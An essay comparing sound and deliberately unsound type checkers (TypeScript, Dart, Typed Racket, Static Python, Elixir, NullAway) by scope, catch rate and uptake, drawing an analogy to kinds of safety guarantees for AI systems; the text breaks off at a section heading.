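# Trading soundness for adoption in safety guarantees for AI systems

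## What a soundness guarantee promises

A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects uses of data that do not fit the data's declared kind, such as capitalizing a number. The checker is sound if it never approves a program that can produce an error it claims to rule out. Several of the most popular checkers are unsound by design. The best known belongs to TypeScript, which Microsoft released in 2012 as an extension of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Millions of developers use TypeScript, according to Microsoft's *Ten Years of TypeScript* (2022). Several sound checkers have never gained many users.

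Loose type checkers rest on a bet that a guarantee with gaps that many people use may prevent more errors than a complete one that few people accept. Anyone who wants guarantees about AI systems faces a similar choice. Some are mathematical proofs about narrow properties. Others are filters, trained behaviour or company promises, which cover far more systems but fail some of the time. To compare them, we need to know exactly what a guarantee promises, and type checkers are a good place to learn this because their guarantees are unusually precise.

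### What a type checker does

The following program is a shortened version of one in TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the language's handbook.

```ts
function greet(name: string) {
  console.log("Hello, " + name.toUpperCase());
}
greet(42);
```

The first line declares that `greet` takes a string, which is a piece of text. The second line converts the text to capitals and prints it. The last line passes the function a number, which would crash the program because numbers have no `toUpperCase` operation. The checker catches this without running the program. It compares the declared type of `name` with the type of `42`, finds that they don't match, and reports an error. JavaScript alone has no such check, so the programmer would learn of the mistake only when that line ran, perhaps on a customer's computer.

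### The list of forbidden errors

No checker rules out everything that can go wrong. *Type Unsoundness in Practice* (Mezzetti, Møller and Strocco, 2016), a study of Google's language Dart, therefore defines soundness relative to a set of errors that the checker's designers choose to forbid. A checker is sound if no program that passes it can produce any error in that set.

For most of the study, the list of errors that a sound checker must rule out had two entries. One was using an operation or field that an object does not have, as in `greet(42)`. The other was storing a value in a variable whose declared type it does not match. The list omitted several familiar causes of crashes: using null (a placeholder for a missing value) as if it were a real object, reading past the end of an array, and failed casts, where the programmer tells the language to treat a value as a type it does not have.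 A checker could be sound by this definition and still approve a program that crashes in all of these ways.

The textbook chapter *Safety and Soundness* points out that every soundness theorem comes with a published set of permitted errors, which programmers accept when they adopt the language. In return, any error outside that set provably cannot happen. The usual proof has two halves. "Progress" means that an approved program which has not yet finished can always take another step. "Preservation" means that the step leaves the type of the result unchanged. For example, the expression 5 + (2 * 3) has the type Number. One step turns it into 5 + 6, which is still a Number, and another turns it into 11, also a Number. Applying the two halves repeatedly shows that an approved program of any length never reaches a forbidden error.

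Soundness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A checker with an empty list of forbidden errors is sound, and so is one that rejects every program, but neither is useful. The value of a sound checker therefore depends on which errors are on its list and how much harmless code it rejects.

### Why no checker is perfect

A false alarm is a warning about something that cannot go wrong, and a missed error is a forbidden error that the checker does not report. No checker for a general-purpose language can avoid both and also be automatic, meaning that it reaches an answer on every program without human help.

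*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) derives the limit from Alan Turing's 1937 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. To apply this to the example above, suppose we add the line `greet(42)` to the end of any program P that commits no type error of its own. The combined program commits a type error exactly when P stops. A perfect checker would report an error when P stops and report none when P runs forever, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every interesting question about what programs compute. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove the stronger result that a checker cannot always decide whether a program can fail, even if it only has to handle programs that are certain to stop.

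Even for a tiny program, it can be hard to determine whether a particular call can ever happen. Suppose a program reads three integers of any size and calls `greet(42)` only if their cubes add up to 42. Whether such integers exist was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when it was solved after more than a million hours of computing. A perfect checker would have had to solve that problem to determine whether the program could ever call `greet(42)`.

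So designers have to give something up. In formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification, they usually give up automation, because people must write the specification and often guide the proof. Designers of sound type checkers accept false alarms. Consider this line:

```ts
greet(Math.random() >= 0 ? "Ann" : 42);
```

`Math.random()` never produces a negative number, so the program always picks "Ann" and nothing can go wrong. The checker still rejects the line because it tracks kinds of data and does not work out which branch the program will take. Designers of unsound checkers accept missed errors, usually to spare programmers some of these false alarms. TypeScript produces false alarms and also misses errors, since it rejects the harmless line above and approves the harmful program in the next example.

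Rice's theorem does not by itself justify a single missed error. Designers can always have soundness if they tolerate enough false alarms. When they choose otherwise, they are making a judgement about users, and Møller and Schwartzbach state the usual ground for it bluntly: nobody will use a bug-finding tool that reports many false positives. (Testers use the word "sound" the other way round, for a tool whose every reported error is genuine, even if it misses some.)

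### A list of dogs with a cat in it

TypeScript's checker approves the following program, which then crashes.

```ts
class Animal { name = "unnamed"; }                               // 1
class Dog extends Animal { bark() { console.log("Woof"); } }     // 2
class Cat extends Animal { purr() { console.log("Purr"); } }     // 3
function addCat(list: Animal[]) { list.push(new Cat()); }        // 4
const dogs: Dog[] = [new Dog()];                                 // 5
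addCat(dogs);                                                    // 6
for (const dog of dogs) { dog.bark(); }                          // 7
```

Lines 1 to 3 declare that dogs and cats are animals, that dogs can bark and that cats can purr. Line 4 defines a function that adds a cat to a list of animals, which is harmless because a cat is an animal. Line 5 makes a list of dogs with one dog in it, and line 6 passes that list to `addCat`. The checker allows this because it treats a list of dogs as a kind of list of animals. But the function receives the original list, not a copy, so `dogs` now contains a cat. On line 7 the checker still treats every member of `dogs` as a dog. The first member barks, but the second has no `bark` operation, so the program stops with the same kind of error that the checker reported for `greet(42)`.

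Heiber posted a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in 2020, and a contributor called jcalz answered by tracing such failures to a combination of three features: a dog counts as an animal, two names can refer to the same list, and the program can change the list. Programmers want each of these features, but removing any one of them prevents the failure. For example, if line 4 had declared its list as read-only, the checker would have rejected the attempt to add a cat.

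The sound rule would reject a list of dogs wherever a function asks for a changeable list of animals. TypeScript's *FAQ (For Issue Filers)* explains why the team did not adopt it. Passing a list of dogs to a function that only checks whether the animals in a list are awake is correct, but the sound rule would reject the call unless the function's list were marked as read-only. Much existing JavaScript is written this way, without such marks.

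Java and C# have the same rule for arrays. Eric Lippert, who worked on Microsoft's C# language, called it "broken". According to his *Covariance and Contravariance in C#, Part 2* (2007), the designers of the system beneath C# copied the rule from Java because they wanted to support Java-like languages, and C# then adopted it. But Java and C# check every write to such an array while the program runs, as Mezzetti and colleagues note, so the program would stop on line 4, when the cat went in. TypeScript has no such check, and the failure appears later, at a line that contains no mistake.

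Sometimes the error does not surface at all. In *Explaining TS's handling of array variance checking*, the blogger prescientmoon gives an example in which a function adds the text "oops" to a list of numbers. The program then copies "oops" into a variable declared as a number, prints it and carries on. JavaScript also raises no error when a program reads a property that an object lacks. It returns `undefined` and continues. The program crashes only when it tries to call a missing operation.

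### A declared non-goal

TypeScript's unsoundness is deliberate. The project's design goals list "apply a sound or 'provably correct' type system" as a non-goal. The team says it aims instead to "strike a balance between correctness and productivity". *Soundness*, a TypeScript page for learners, describes a trade-off between simplicity, usability and soundness, in which the goal of supporting all existing JavaScript favours the first two.

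A hole is a place where designers knowingly let a forbidden error pass, unlike a bug in the checker, which is unintended. The difference matters for any comparison with AI, where many failures surprise everyone. In *Understanding TypeScript*, Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen wrote out the rules of an early version of the language mathematically and split them into a core that they could prove safe and a layer of deliberately unsafe additions. They also found some unintended mistakes, which they reported to the team. Despite the holes, they judged the checker more than adequate for finding bugs and powering editing tools, but perhaps not good enough for uses that need precise guarantees, such as security.

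### Gradual typing and "any"

The widest hole in TypeScript is a type called `any`. It switches the checker off for one value.

```ts
const reply: any = 42;
greet(reply);
```

If the number in the first example is labeled `any`, the checker approves the program and it crashes. Whatever a program reads out of an `any` value is also labeled `any`. Programmers can write the label to silence a warning. The checker also applies it when it cannot work out a type, unless programmers turn on an option that forbids this.

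Such a type allows gradual typing, in which checked and unchecked code work together in one program, so that programmers can add types piece by piece. A company with a million lines of JavaScript can start with one file and treat the rest as `any`. Gradual typing can still be sound. In the academic version, the language inserts a check wherever a value crosses from unchecked into checked code, so `greet(reply)` would stop at the call with a message that it had received a number instead of a string. TypeScript can't make these checks because it deletes all types when it converts a program to JavaScript. In *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2014) built a variant that restores soundness through stricter rules and added checks, though such checks take time whenever the program runs.

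### Scope, catch rate and uptake

A strict guarantee holds in every case within its stated scope, provided its assumptions are true. A leaky guarantee reduces the failures it covers but does not rule them out. A strict guarantee does not necessarily prevent more harm than a leaky one, because strictness is only one of the factors that determine how much harm a guarantee prevents.

Scope is the share of all relevant failures that the guarantee is about. When designers leave null errors off the list, they shrink the scope, and the checker stays as sound as before. Catch rate is the share of failures within the scope that the guarantee stops. The cat among the dogs lowers TypeScript's catch rate, and so does every `any`. Uptake is the share of programs, systems or developers that use the guarantee at all. As a first approximation,

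share of failures prevented = scope × catch rate × uptake.

Suppose two checkers each have a scope of 20%. The sound one catches every failure within its scope, but only 5% of programs use it, so it prevents 1% of all failures (20% × 100% × 5%). The unsound one catches 60% of the failures within its scope, and half of all programs use it, so it prevents 6% (20% × 60% × 50%). Soundness tends to reduce adoption because catching the last missed failures usually means more false alarms, which drive users away.

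The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly over programs and do equal harm. If the few users of the sound checker build aircraft controls and the many users of the unsound one build online shops, the sound checker could easily prevent more harm. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but a rate measured on honest mistakes may be a very poor predictor of the rate against an attacker who looks for errors the checker misses.

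### What a guarantee about an AI system can be

An AI system that reads a company's mail and writes replies might send a confidential file to an outsider. At least five kinds of guarantee against this failure are available.

The strictest guarantee is a proof. Engineers could prove that the ordinary software around the AI model never attaches a file marked confidential to outgoing mail, whatever the model produces. An override button for staff in a hurry would be a hole in this guarantee, because it would bypass the check as `any` bypasses a type checker. A confidential file that nobody marked is outside the guarantee's scope, so the proof would remain true even if the software emailed that file.

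A statistical bound allows for some failures. If testers draw 10,000 letters at random from the company's mail and the system leaks nothing, they can be 95% confident that it leaks on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 letters of that sort. The bound holds only if later letters come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover letters from someone who is trying to extract a file.

A filter is a second program that inspects each reply and blocks those that seem to contain secrets. Its operators choose how strict it is, and a setting that lets some leaks through so that normal business can continue is a hole of the same kind as TypeScript's rule for lists. With trained behaviour, developers train the model itself to refuse. They cannot tell from the result which requests will get past it, so most of its failures surprise them. Only the failures they knew about when they released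 the model count as holes.

Finally, the company that makes the system can make a commitment, such as promising not to sell it until outside testers have tried to make it leak. The loophole in a commitment is usually a clause, such as one that lets management waive the test if a competitor has already released a similar product.

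## The cost of soundness in languages already in use

Researchers have measured how much the run-time checks of sound gradual typing slow programs in several languages. The slowdown ranges from none to more than a hundredfold.

### Tests and wrappers

A checker that approves a whole program can discard the types before the program runs, because no value of the wrong type can appear while it runs. Mixing in untyped code removes that assurance. In *GTP Benchmarks for Gradual Typing Performance*, Greenman describes a typed function that averages a list of whole numbers. Untyped code could pass it the word "hello", a list with an "X" in it, or the function itself.

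How much testing a sound language must do depends on the value. A number needs one quick test, while a list needs a test of every element. Even that is not enough if untyped code keeps hold of the list and can change it afterwards. Functions are harder still, since no test can show in advance what a function will return. For such values the language hands over a wrapper, an object that stands in for the original and tests each later use. Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2017), in *Sound Gradual Typing*, illustrate this with a typed module that shares a list of integers with an untyped one. Simplified and translated into JavaScript, their wrapper looks like this:

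```js
function wrap(list) {
  return {
    read(i) { return list[i]; },
    write(i, value) {
      if (!Number.isInteger(value)) throw new Error("expected integer");
      list[i] = value;
    }
  };
}
```

The untyped module receives the wrapper instead of the list. If it tries to write the word "inconceivable!" into the list, the program stops at that line, where the mistake is.

Each wrapper takes up memory, and every read or write through it takes extra steps. The compiler must also assume that any value might be a wrapper, so it cannot produce the fastest code even for values that are not. A value can gain a new wrapper each time it crosses the boundary. Bauman and colleagues found more than 2,000 layers around parts of one data structure in an image-processing program.

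Even a tiny program can cross the boundary very often. *Corpse Reviver* (Moy, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-module program that finds prime numbers. One module defines endless lists, in which a small function computes the rest of the list on request, and the other uses these lists to filter out numbers that are not prime. Finding the 6,666th prime creates and calls almost 45 million of these small functions. If only the list module has types, the language has to wrap these functions.

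### The Typed Racket study

The best-known measurements come from Typed Racket, a sound gradually typed version of the Lisp-family language Racket. Programmers add types one module (usually one file) at a time. For *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (2016), Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues prepared a typed and an untyped version of every module in twelve programs. They timed every possible mixture of typed and untyped modules 30 times and divided the average by the running time of the fully untyped program. A program with n modules has 2ⁿ mixtures, so the smallest program, with two modules, had 4 and the largest, with sixteen, had 65,536. They counted a slowdown of up to 3 times as good enough to deliver to customers, which was generous because they expected most companies to tolerate 2 times at most.

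One of the twelve, suffixtree, is a library that finds the longest stretch of text that two strings share. Each of its six modules can be typed or untyped, which gives 64 mixtures. The fully typed version took about 0.7 times as long to run as the untyped version, because the compiler could use the types to produce faster code. Nearly all the mixtures in between were slower than the untyped version. The average running time was 53 times as long, and the worst was 105 times as long. Only 6 of the 64 mixtures, or 9%, took no more than 3 times as long. Another 8 took between 3 and 10 times as long, which the researchers considered usable during development.

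Suppose a programmer converts the library one module at a time, in the following order.

| Module that gains types | Running time (untyped program = 1) |
|---|---|
| none yet | 1 |
| label | 88 |
| structs | 104 |
| main | 104 |
| ukkonen | 99 |
| lcs | 103 |
| data | 0.7 |

The first step makes the program 88 times slower, and it stays very slow until the sixth and last step. A team that stopped before then would have a program too slow to release, even if it had done most of the work. The cause is the data module, which defines the structures that the other modules constantly pass around. As long as data is untyped and its neighbours are typed, those structures keep crossing the boundary between typed and untyped code. A programmer who knew this would have started by adding types to data and label, but the program would still be about 13 times slower than the untyped version. Adding types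 to structs as well would only reduce the slowdown to about 5 times.

The other programs varied widely. The worst mixture of morse-code, a training program for Morse code, took 1.95 times as long as the untyped version. No mixture of lnm, which draws graphs, took more than 1.14 times as long, and the fully typed version ran more than three times faster than the untyped one. These two and one other program stayed within 3 times the untyped running time in every mixture. Six of the twelve programs had at least one mixture that was more than 50 times slower, and in four of them fewer than a tenth of the mixtures stayed within 3 times.

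Takikawa and colleagues concluded that sound gradual typing was dead with the compilers of the time. They gave every mixture equal weight, though, and a team that measures its program's speed while converting modules would avoid many of the slow ones. They tried to allow for this by counting how many mixtures could reach an acceptable speed if the programmer converted up to two more modules, choosing the best ones. Several programs did well by this measure, but others were still slow. They also acknowledged that their programs were small and that a better compiler might remove part of the cost. Typed Racket had users in companies and open-source projects, which suggested that some people had found ways around the problem.

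### Faster tests and fewer tests

Bauman and colleagues ran ten of the twelve programs on Pycket, an experimental compiler for Racket. Pycket records the path a running program takes through each frequently run loop and produces machine code for exactly that path. It compiles the wrappers' code as part of the loop, so it can drop repeated tests that a value has already passed. The average slowdown was 2.0 times, against 7.8 times for standard Racket. In 72% of mixtures, the slowdown was below 2 times.

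Pycket kept the full guarantee, but it had practical limits. The timings leave out the warm-up period in which Pycket records and compiles, which can be long. Pycket also could not run the two programs that depend on Racket's graphics and outside libraries. By 2017 no widely used JavaScript engine still compiled programs by recording paths in this way, so TypeScript could not have adopted this approach directly.

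*Corpse Reviver* instead presents a tool that removes tests before the program runs. Moy and colleagues' tool reads the untyped modules, works out how they could use the typed ones, and removes every test it can prove will never fail. Most tests can be removed because untyped code usually follows the rules, even though it is free to break them. In the prime-number program, the tool removed all of them. Across twelve programs, the worst slowdown fell from 73.6 times to 1.6, and 95% of mixtures ran less than 1.3 times slower than the untyped version.

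The table below gives the slowdown of the worst mixture for some of the programs. The studies used successive versions of Racket on different machines, so each result is best compared with the Racket figure from the same study.

| Program | Racket (Takikawa and colleagues) | Racket, then Pycket (Bauman and colleagues) | Racket, then with tests removed (Moy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| morse-code | 1.95 | 1.9 → 1.1 | 1.8 → 1.0 |
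| suffixtree | 105.3 | 19.3 → 9.6 | 32.1 → 1.0 |
| snake | 121.5 | 12.7 → 5.7 | 16.4 → 1.6 |
| synth | 85.9 | 66.7 → 10.5 | 73.6 → 1.4 |

The proofs require an analysis before the program runs, which took between 5 seconds and 6 minutes per mixture on average, for programs that are small by industrial standards. The analysis also cannot handle Racket's objects and classes, which excluded 8 of the 20 programs then in the collection. Moy and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem for large applications.

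### Restricting what may cross

Designers can also keep the tests fast by limiting what programmers may write. Muehlboeck and Tate (2017) designed the research language Nom around this idea in *Sound Gradual Typing Is Nominally Alive and Well*. Every object in Nom carries the name of its class, so a test only has to check the name. They report minimal overhead, even on programs earlier researchers had picked out as especially difficult, in exchange for what they call "a small sacrifice in flexibility". Programmers must declare an object's class when they create it, because having the right fields is not enough, as it often is in JavaScript. This is a modest demand for a new language, but existing code would need rewriting.

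Safe TypeScript, the sound variant of TypeScript, imposes such rules on existing code. It distinguishes classes by name and forbids some common JavaScript techniques. On six standard JavaScript programs without type annotations, its run-time tests made the code 2.4 to 72 times slower, and 22 times slower on average. After the designers added types, the average slowdown fell to 6.5%. Takikawa and colleagues point out that this comparison covers only programs with no types and programs with types throughout. The slowdowns in suffixtree occurred in partly typed versions of the program.

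The designers also converted their own compiler, about 90,000 lines of TypeScript, most of which Microsoft's developers had written. The stricter rules produced 478 errors, 98 of them from code that treats a list of one type as a list of another, as in the earlier example of the cat and the dogs. One person dealt with all 478 in about eight hours. Tests at run time then exposed 26 more errors, and the finished compiler ran 15% slower than the same code without the tests. This seems tolerable, but preliminary trials showed a much higher overhead for the next version of TypeScript's compiler, which Microsoft had rewritten to rely less on classes and more on objects described by their fields.

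The strongest evidence from industry comes from Instagram, whose engineers built a sound version of Python called Static Python. Lu, Greenman and colleagues report in *Gradual Soundness* (2022) that after engineers converted hundreds of the web server's thousands of modules, each server could handle 3.7% more requests per second at full load. Types made faster code possible, which saved more time than the tests took.

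Static Python achieves this by offering two levels of guarantee. If a function's parameter is declared as an ordinary Python dictionary (a table of keys and values) with text keys and integer values, the language checks only that the argument is a dictionary, not what it contains. Lu and colleagues call such a type shallow. For the full guarantee, a programmer can use a special checked dictionary, which stores a record of its types and rejects any entry that doesn't match them. Both checks take the same short time whatever the dictionary's size, and neither needs a wrapper around the value. But an ordinary dictionary can't be turned into a checked one after it is created, so changing a function to require a checked dictionary can mean changing all the code that supplies its dictionaries.

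The engineers gave up a good deal to get there. Static Python has no precise types for functions that programs pass around as values, or for types that refer to themselves, such as a tree whose branches are trees. At run time, it doesn't check most types that allow alternatives, such as "a number or a piece of text". Deleting a type annotation can also cause a new error, even though the system is meant to let programmers add types at their own pace. When Lu and colleagues wrote out the rules mathematically and compared them with the working system, they found 21 significant problems, including five mistakes that broke soundness.

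Part of Static Python's speed comes from its compiler, as earlier work on shallow tests suggests. *Optimizing and Evaluating Transient Gradual Typing* (Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied Reticulated Python, a research version of Python that uses such tests throughout. On the standard version of Python, programs became up to 6 times slower as they gained types. An analysis that removed redundant tests, combined with a compiler that works while the program runs, reduced the overall overhead to zero.

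### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Adding types can still slow programs down. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Selection of Type Annotations for Performance Improvement in Gradual Typing*, give an example in which a value passes from an untyped library function through a variable `x` and back into untyped code. Declaring `x` to be an integer adds three conversions between typed and untyped values without making any part of the program faster. Their tool keeps only the types that are unlikely to cause such round trips. Of 41 Reticulated Python programs, 32 ran faster with the selected types than with the full set, and 6 ran at about the same speed.

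Soundness slows programs less in languages designed for gradual typing. *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (Romero, Isla and colleagues, 2025) presents GrEv, a compiler for a small research language with sound gradual types. Programs compiled with GrEv ran as fast as those compiled with Grift, previously the reference compiler for that language, and sometimes faster. Their speed also varied less as they went from untyped to typed. The language has both functions as values and mutable data, the two features that make wrappers necessary, so the result covers the difficult cases. No widely used language has adopted such a compiler yet.

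The most important recent case is Elixir, which companies such as Discord use for systems that serve many users at once. Its designers began adding types in 2022, when a large body of untyped Elixir code already existed. According to *Elixir v1.20 released* (Valim, 2026), the June 2026 version checks every Elixir program without requiring annotations and keeps gradual types sound without additional tests at run time.

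This is possible because Elixir programs already contain the tests. The virtual machine, the software that runs them, checks the type of a value before most basic operations. Castagna and Duboc (2024), in *Guard Analysis and Safe Erasure Gradual Typing*, worked out how a checker can take advantage of that. Consider two functions:

```elixir
def second(x), do: elem(x, 1)
def inc_second(x), do: elem(x, 1) + 1
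```

Elixir counts from zero, so the first function, `second`, returns the second item of a group of values. Without type information about `x`, the checker can't guarantee anything about the result. The second function adds 1 to that item, and the virtual machine can only add numbers. So if the call returns, the result is a number, whatever untyped code passed in. Castagna and Duboc call such functions "strong". A programmer who wants the same guarantee for `second` can write a test into the function, as many Elixir programmers do anyway. Without that test, the checker labels the result as unknown.

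So Elixir gives up precision for soundness, and its guarantee is also limited. Any value a program produces has the type the checker assigned, but an approved program can still stop on a type error that the virtual machine catches. For existing code, Elixir also warns only when an operation is certain to fail if it runs. If a value may be either a number or text, for example, the checker doesn't warn about dividing it by 100, because the division might succeed. Valim explains that too many false alarms in existing programs would quickly destroy trust in the checker.

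Type checking takes little time. In five large Elixir projects, Castagna and Duboc found that it took between 2.4% and 8.5% of compile time with version 1.19. In the largest, with more than a million lines, it took about 19 seconds out of 229. Precise types can still make checking slow in some cases. One check took 10 seconds until an improvement in version 1.20 cut it to 25 milliseconds, according to Elixir (2026). Programmers cannot yet write types for their own functions, and adding that ability will be harder. Valim makes that step conditional on several things, including efficient support for types that refer to themselves, which Static Python also left out.

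### Which costs are inherent

When typed code receives a value from code that nobody has checked, a sound language must test the value, prove in advance that the test would succeed, refuse to let the value cross, or promise less about it. Each option has a drawback, so soundness always requires giving something up, but it need not be speed. *Corpse Reviver* adds analysis time instead, while Nom gives up some flexibility and Elixir some precision. Slowdowns of a hundred times are not inherent in soundness, since the same programs later ran at nearly full speed with the same guarantee.

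Soundness also does not slow down a program that has types throughout. In the Typed Racket study, eight of the twelve programs ran at most 3% slower fully typed than untyped, and several ran faster. Most of the other four relied on libraries that still had no types. The slowdown arises at the boundary between typed and untyped code, which exists because programmers wrote so much code before types were added. Languages that had strict types from the start, such as Rust, have much less of this slowdown.

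Adding soundness late is hard for two further reasons. Existing programs are full of patterns that a sound checker handles badly, such as sharing mutable lists. The designers of a type system also often do not control the software that runs the programs. Instagram could install its own version of Python on its own servers, and Elixir's virtual machine happened to run the necessary tests already. TypeScript programs, however, run in browsers made by several companies, and those browsers do not check TypeScript's types.

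False alarms are also unavoidable, at least for an automatic checker, because of the limit that Turing and Rice established. Late adoption affects when programmers see the checker's error reports. Someone who writes new code under sound rules gets them one by one and can adjust along the way, whereas the developers of Safe TypeScript got 478 at once for a compiler that already worked.

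## How much deliberate holes let through

Several studies have measured, on real programs, how many false alarms deliberate holes prevent and how many errors they let through.

### Closing the holes in Dart

The designers of Google's Dart defended its unsoundness mostly with examples. The language specification defended one hole on the ground that sound rules "fly in the face of programmer intuition". Mezzetti and colleagues divided Dart's unsoundness into ten holes, wrote a sound rule to replace each, and counted the new warnings in about 1,900 published libraries and applications, 2.4 million lines in all. (Google later made the language sound.)

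One hole comes from leaving out types:

```dart
var x = 5;
x.shout();
```

In Dart as of 2016, a variable without a declared type had the type `dynamic`, Dart's equivalent of TypeScript's `any`, so this program passed the checker and then crashed. The sound rule warns about any operation on `x` that some objects don't support. Dart's style guide recommended omitting types on local variables, so this rule produced a great many warnings.

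Another hole concerns classes that replace part of a class they extend:

```dart
class Shape { int width() => 10; }
class Circle extends Shape { num width() => 2.5; }
void main() {
  Shape s = new Circle();
  print(s.width().isOdd);
}
```

`Shape` declares that `width` returns a whole number (`int`), but `Circle`, which counts as a `Shape`, returns any kind of number (`num`). The last line checks whether the width is odd, an operation only whole numbers have, so the program crashes. The sound rule requires `Circle`'s replacement for `width` to return a whole number too. Dart had a similar hole for the inputs of replaced operations, and two more for functions that programs pass as values.

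The table shows how many projects got more than five new warnings when Mezzetti and colleagues closed each hole.

| What the hole allows | Projects with more than five new warnings |
|---|---|
| Any operation on an untyped value | 75% |
| An untyped value in a variable with a simple type, such as a number | 70% |
| An untyped list or other container in place of a typed one | 52% |
| An untyped function in place of a typed one | 10% |
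| A list of dogs in place of a list of animals, or a general value in a more specific variable | 9% to 18% each |
| Mismatched replacements and function types (four holes together) | 2.8% |

The researchers then examined 51 of the new warnings by hand. About two thirds pointed to mistakes that a programmer could fix by changing a few type annotations. The rest would have required changes to the program itself, the standard library or the type system. Most of these arose because the standard library relied on untyped values or because Dart had no way to write functions that work for many types, and none came from programmers cleverly exploiting the looser rules.

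The four holes in the last row differed in how often the warnings were useful: for replaced operations, 17 of the 20 warnings examined pointed to easy fixes, but for function types only 6 of 15 did. The sample is small, the researchers made the judgements themselves, and many of the mistakes were misleading annotations that might never cause a crash. Still, closing the holes for replaced operations would have annoyed very few people, and most of the resulting warnings would have been justified.

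The holes did not save Google much work either. Implementing all ten sound rules took 121 lines of code in the checker and 42 in the software that runs Dart programs, although a sound type system that programmers found comfortable would have needed more code.

Counting warnings understates the disruption for lists because Dart could also compare types while a program ran. The stricter rule for lists and other containers affected 81% of 1,032 test files, compared with 1.8% for the stricter rules for function types.

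### Broken assumptions in Clousot

New warnings show what a hole spares programmers, but not how many errors get through it. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, looked for those errors. They studied Clousot, a commercial static analyser (a tool that looks for likely bugs in code without running it) for languages such as C#. Clousot examines one method, or function, at a time and takes certain things for granted about the rest of the program. Here is a simplified example:

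```csharp
void Reset(int[] a, int[] b) {
  a[0] = 0;
  b[0] = 1;
  Debug.Assert(a[0] == 0);
}
```

The last line states that the first entry of `a` is still zero. Clousot accepts this because it assumes that `a` and `b` are different arrays. If another part of the program passes the same array twice, the statement is false.

Over two years, Christakis and colleagues compiled a list of Clousot's unsound assumptions by reading about the tool, testing it and questioning its designers. They then built software that marks the places in a program where Clousot relies on one of these assumptions and records whether the assumption holds when the program runs. They used it on the test suites of six open-source projects.

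Of the 978 methods analysed, 326 involved none of the recorded assumptions, though many of these were trivial, such as methods that only return a stored value. The tests ran 396 of the other 652. In 55 of those, at least one assumption was false. The share ranged from 2% to 26% by project.

The researchers found 70 places where an assumption had failed. They read the methods containing these places, considering every path through the code, not just those the tests had taken, and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a false assumption. In a password-hashing library, for example, the assumption that whole numbers never grow too large for their storage failed more than 100 million times. All these failures came from four places in one loop, where the programmers apparently expected numbers to overflow.

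This is good evidence that a false assumption is often harmless, but the study's design has limits. Every test passed, so the developers had already fixed any bugs that the tests could reveal. The tests never ran 256 of the methods that relied on assumptions, and an assumption that holds for every test input may fail for others, especially if an attacker chooses them. Christakis and colleagues also did not record some of Clousot's assumptions, such as the assumption that code running at the same time does not interfere. Even if the 70 places were a random sample, finding no missed errors among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

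### Crashes at Uber

Crash reports from released software avoid part of this problem, because customers do things testers never thought of. In *NullAway*, Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan (2019) examined such reports from Uber's Android apps. NullAway, Uber's checker for null errors (uses of a missing value) in Java, has several deliberate holes. For example, it assumes that calling a method never changes a value the program has just tested for null, and that libraries without null annotations never return null and always accept it.

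In 30 days, Uber recorded 100 distinct null crashes in apps that NullAway had checked. They had the following causes:

- 64 involved library code without annotations.
- 17 occurred where programmers had overridden the checker, usually to adopt it faster or because they wrongly believed that a value could not be null.
- 17 occurred because other software had altered the program after the check or had bypassed its types.
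- 2 did not fit any of these groups.

None of the crashes came from NullAway's assumptions about the code it had fully checked. But Uber's programmers seldom change data objects after creating them, so the assumption about method calls may be less safe elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues had no crash figures from before Uber began using null checkers, so they could not say how many errors such tools had prevented.

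The hole for libraries was behind most of the crashes at Uber, but closing it would produce many false alarms. When the developers treated every library value as possibly null, they got so many that the tool was unusable on a large program. Banerjee and colleagues also ran a stricter checker on 18 open-source projects that already used NullAway. It gave 404 additional warnings, and none of the 122 they inspected pointed to a real bug. Of those 122, 79 concerned library code, so the hole had spared programmers most of these false alarms.

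The other holes seem to be a better tradeoff. They spared programmers false alarms and caused none of the recorded crashes. NullAway also lengthened builds of the open-source programs by only 15% on average, while the stricter checker made them take five times as long, partly because it does more complex checks. Uber could therefore run NullAway on every build.

### Library types that nobody checked

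TypeScript also accepts type descriptions of libraries without checking them against the libraries' code. Many JavaScript libraries come without types, so volunteers write these descriptions and publish them in a shared collection called DefinitelyTyped. The library humanize-ms, for example, converts text such as "1s" into a number. Its description listed the result as always a number, but the library returns `undefined` for text it can't read. A program could therefore pass the checker and then use `undefined` in a calculation.

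*Highly Illogical, Kirk* (Hoeflich, Findler and Serrano, 2022) presents a tool called Scotty that looks for such mismatches. It turns each description into run-time checks, wraps the library in them and runs the library's own tests. Scotty could check 2,069 of the 8,006 descriptions in the collection. For most of the others, it could not obtain the library's code or the library had no working tests. It reported a possible mismatch in 567, or 27% of those it checked.

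The true share of wrong descriptions could be higher or lower. Some reports are false alarms, such as when a test deliberately passes bad data to a library to check its error message. But Scotty also misses any mismatch that the tests don't reveal, and it skips some kinds of types.

Many of the reports were certainly correct, since the collection's maintainers accepted about 100 of the corrections that Hoeflich and colleagues sent them. In 47 of these cases, the library's documentation had left out the relevant behaviour. Another 30 descriptions had apparently never matched the code, and 23 had become wrong when something else changed. The description of the pwd-strength library became wrong the day after volunteers published it, when the library's developers added an option.

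Some wrong descriptions cause false alarms instead of hiding errors. The description of the checksum library left out a valid option, so TypeScript rejected correct programs that used that option.

The maintainers turned down two corrections. One concerned the library ffprobe, which passes its users an error and a result, one of which is always null. Its type description wrongly ruled out null for both. A correct description would have forced programmers to check for an error before using the result, and existing programs without that check would have started failing the checker. The other correction concerned a piece of internal data that the maintainers had deliberately left out so that programmers would not use it directly.

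### Holes that are worth having

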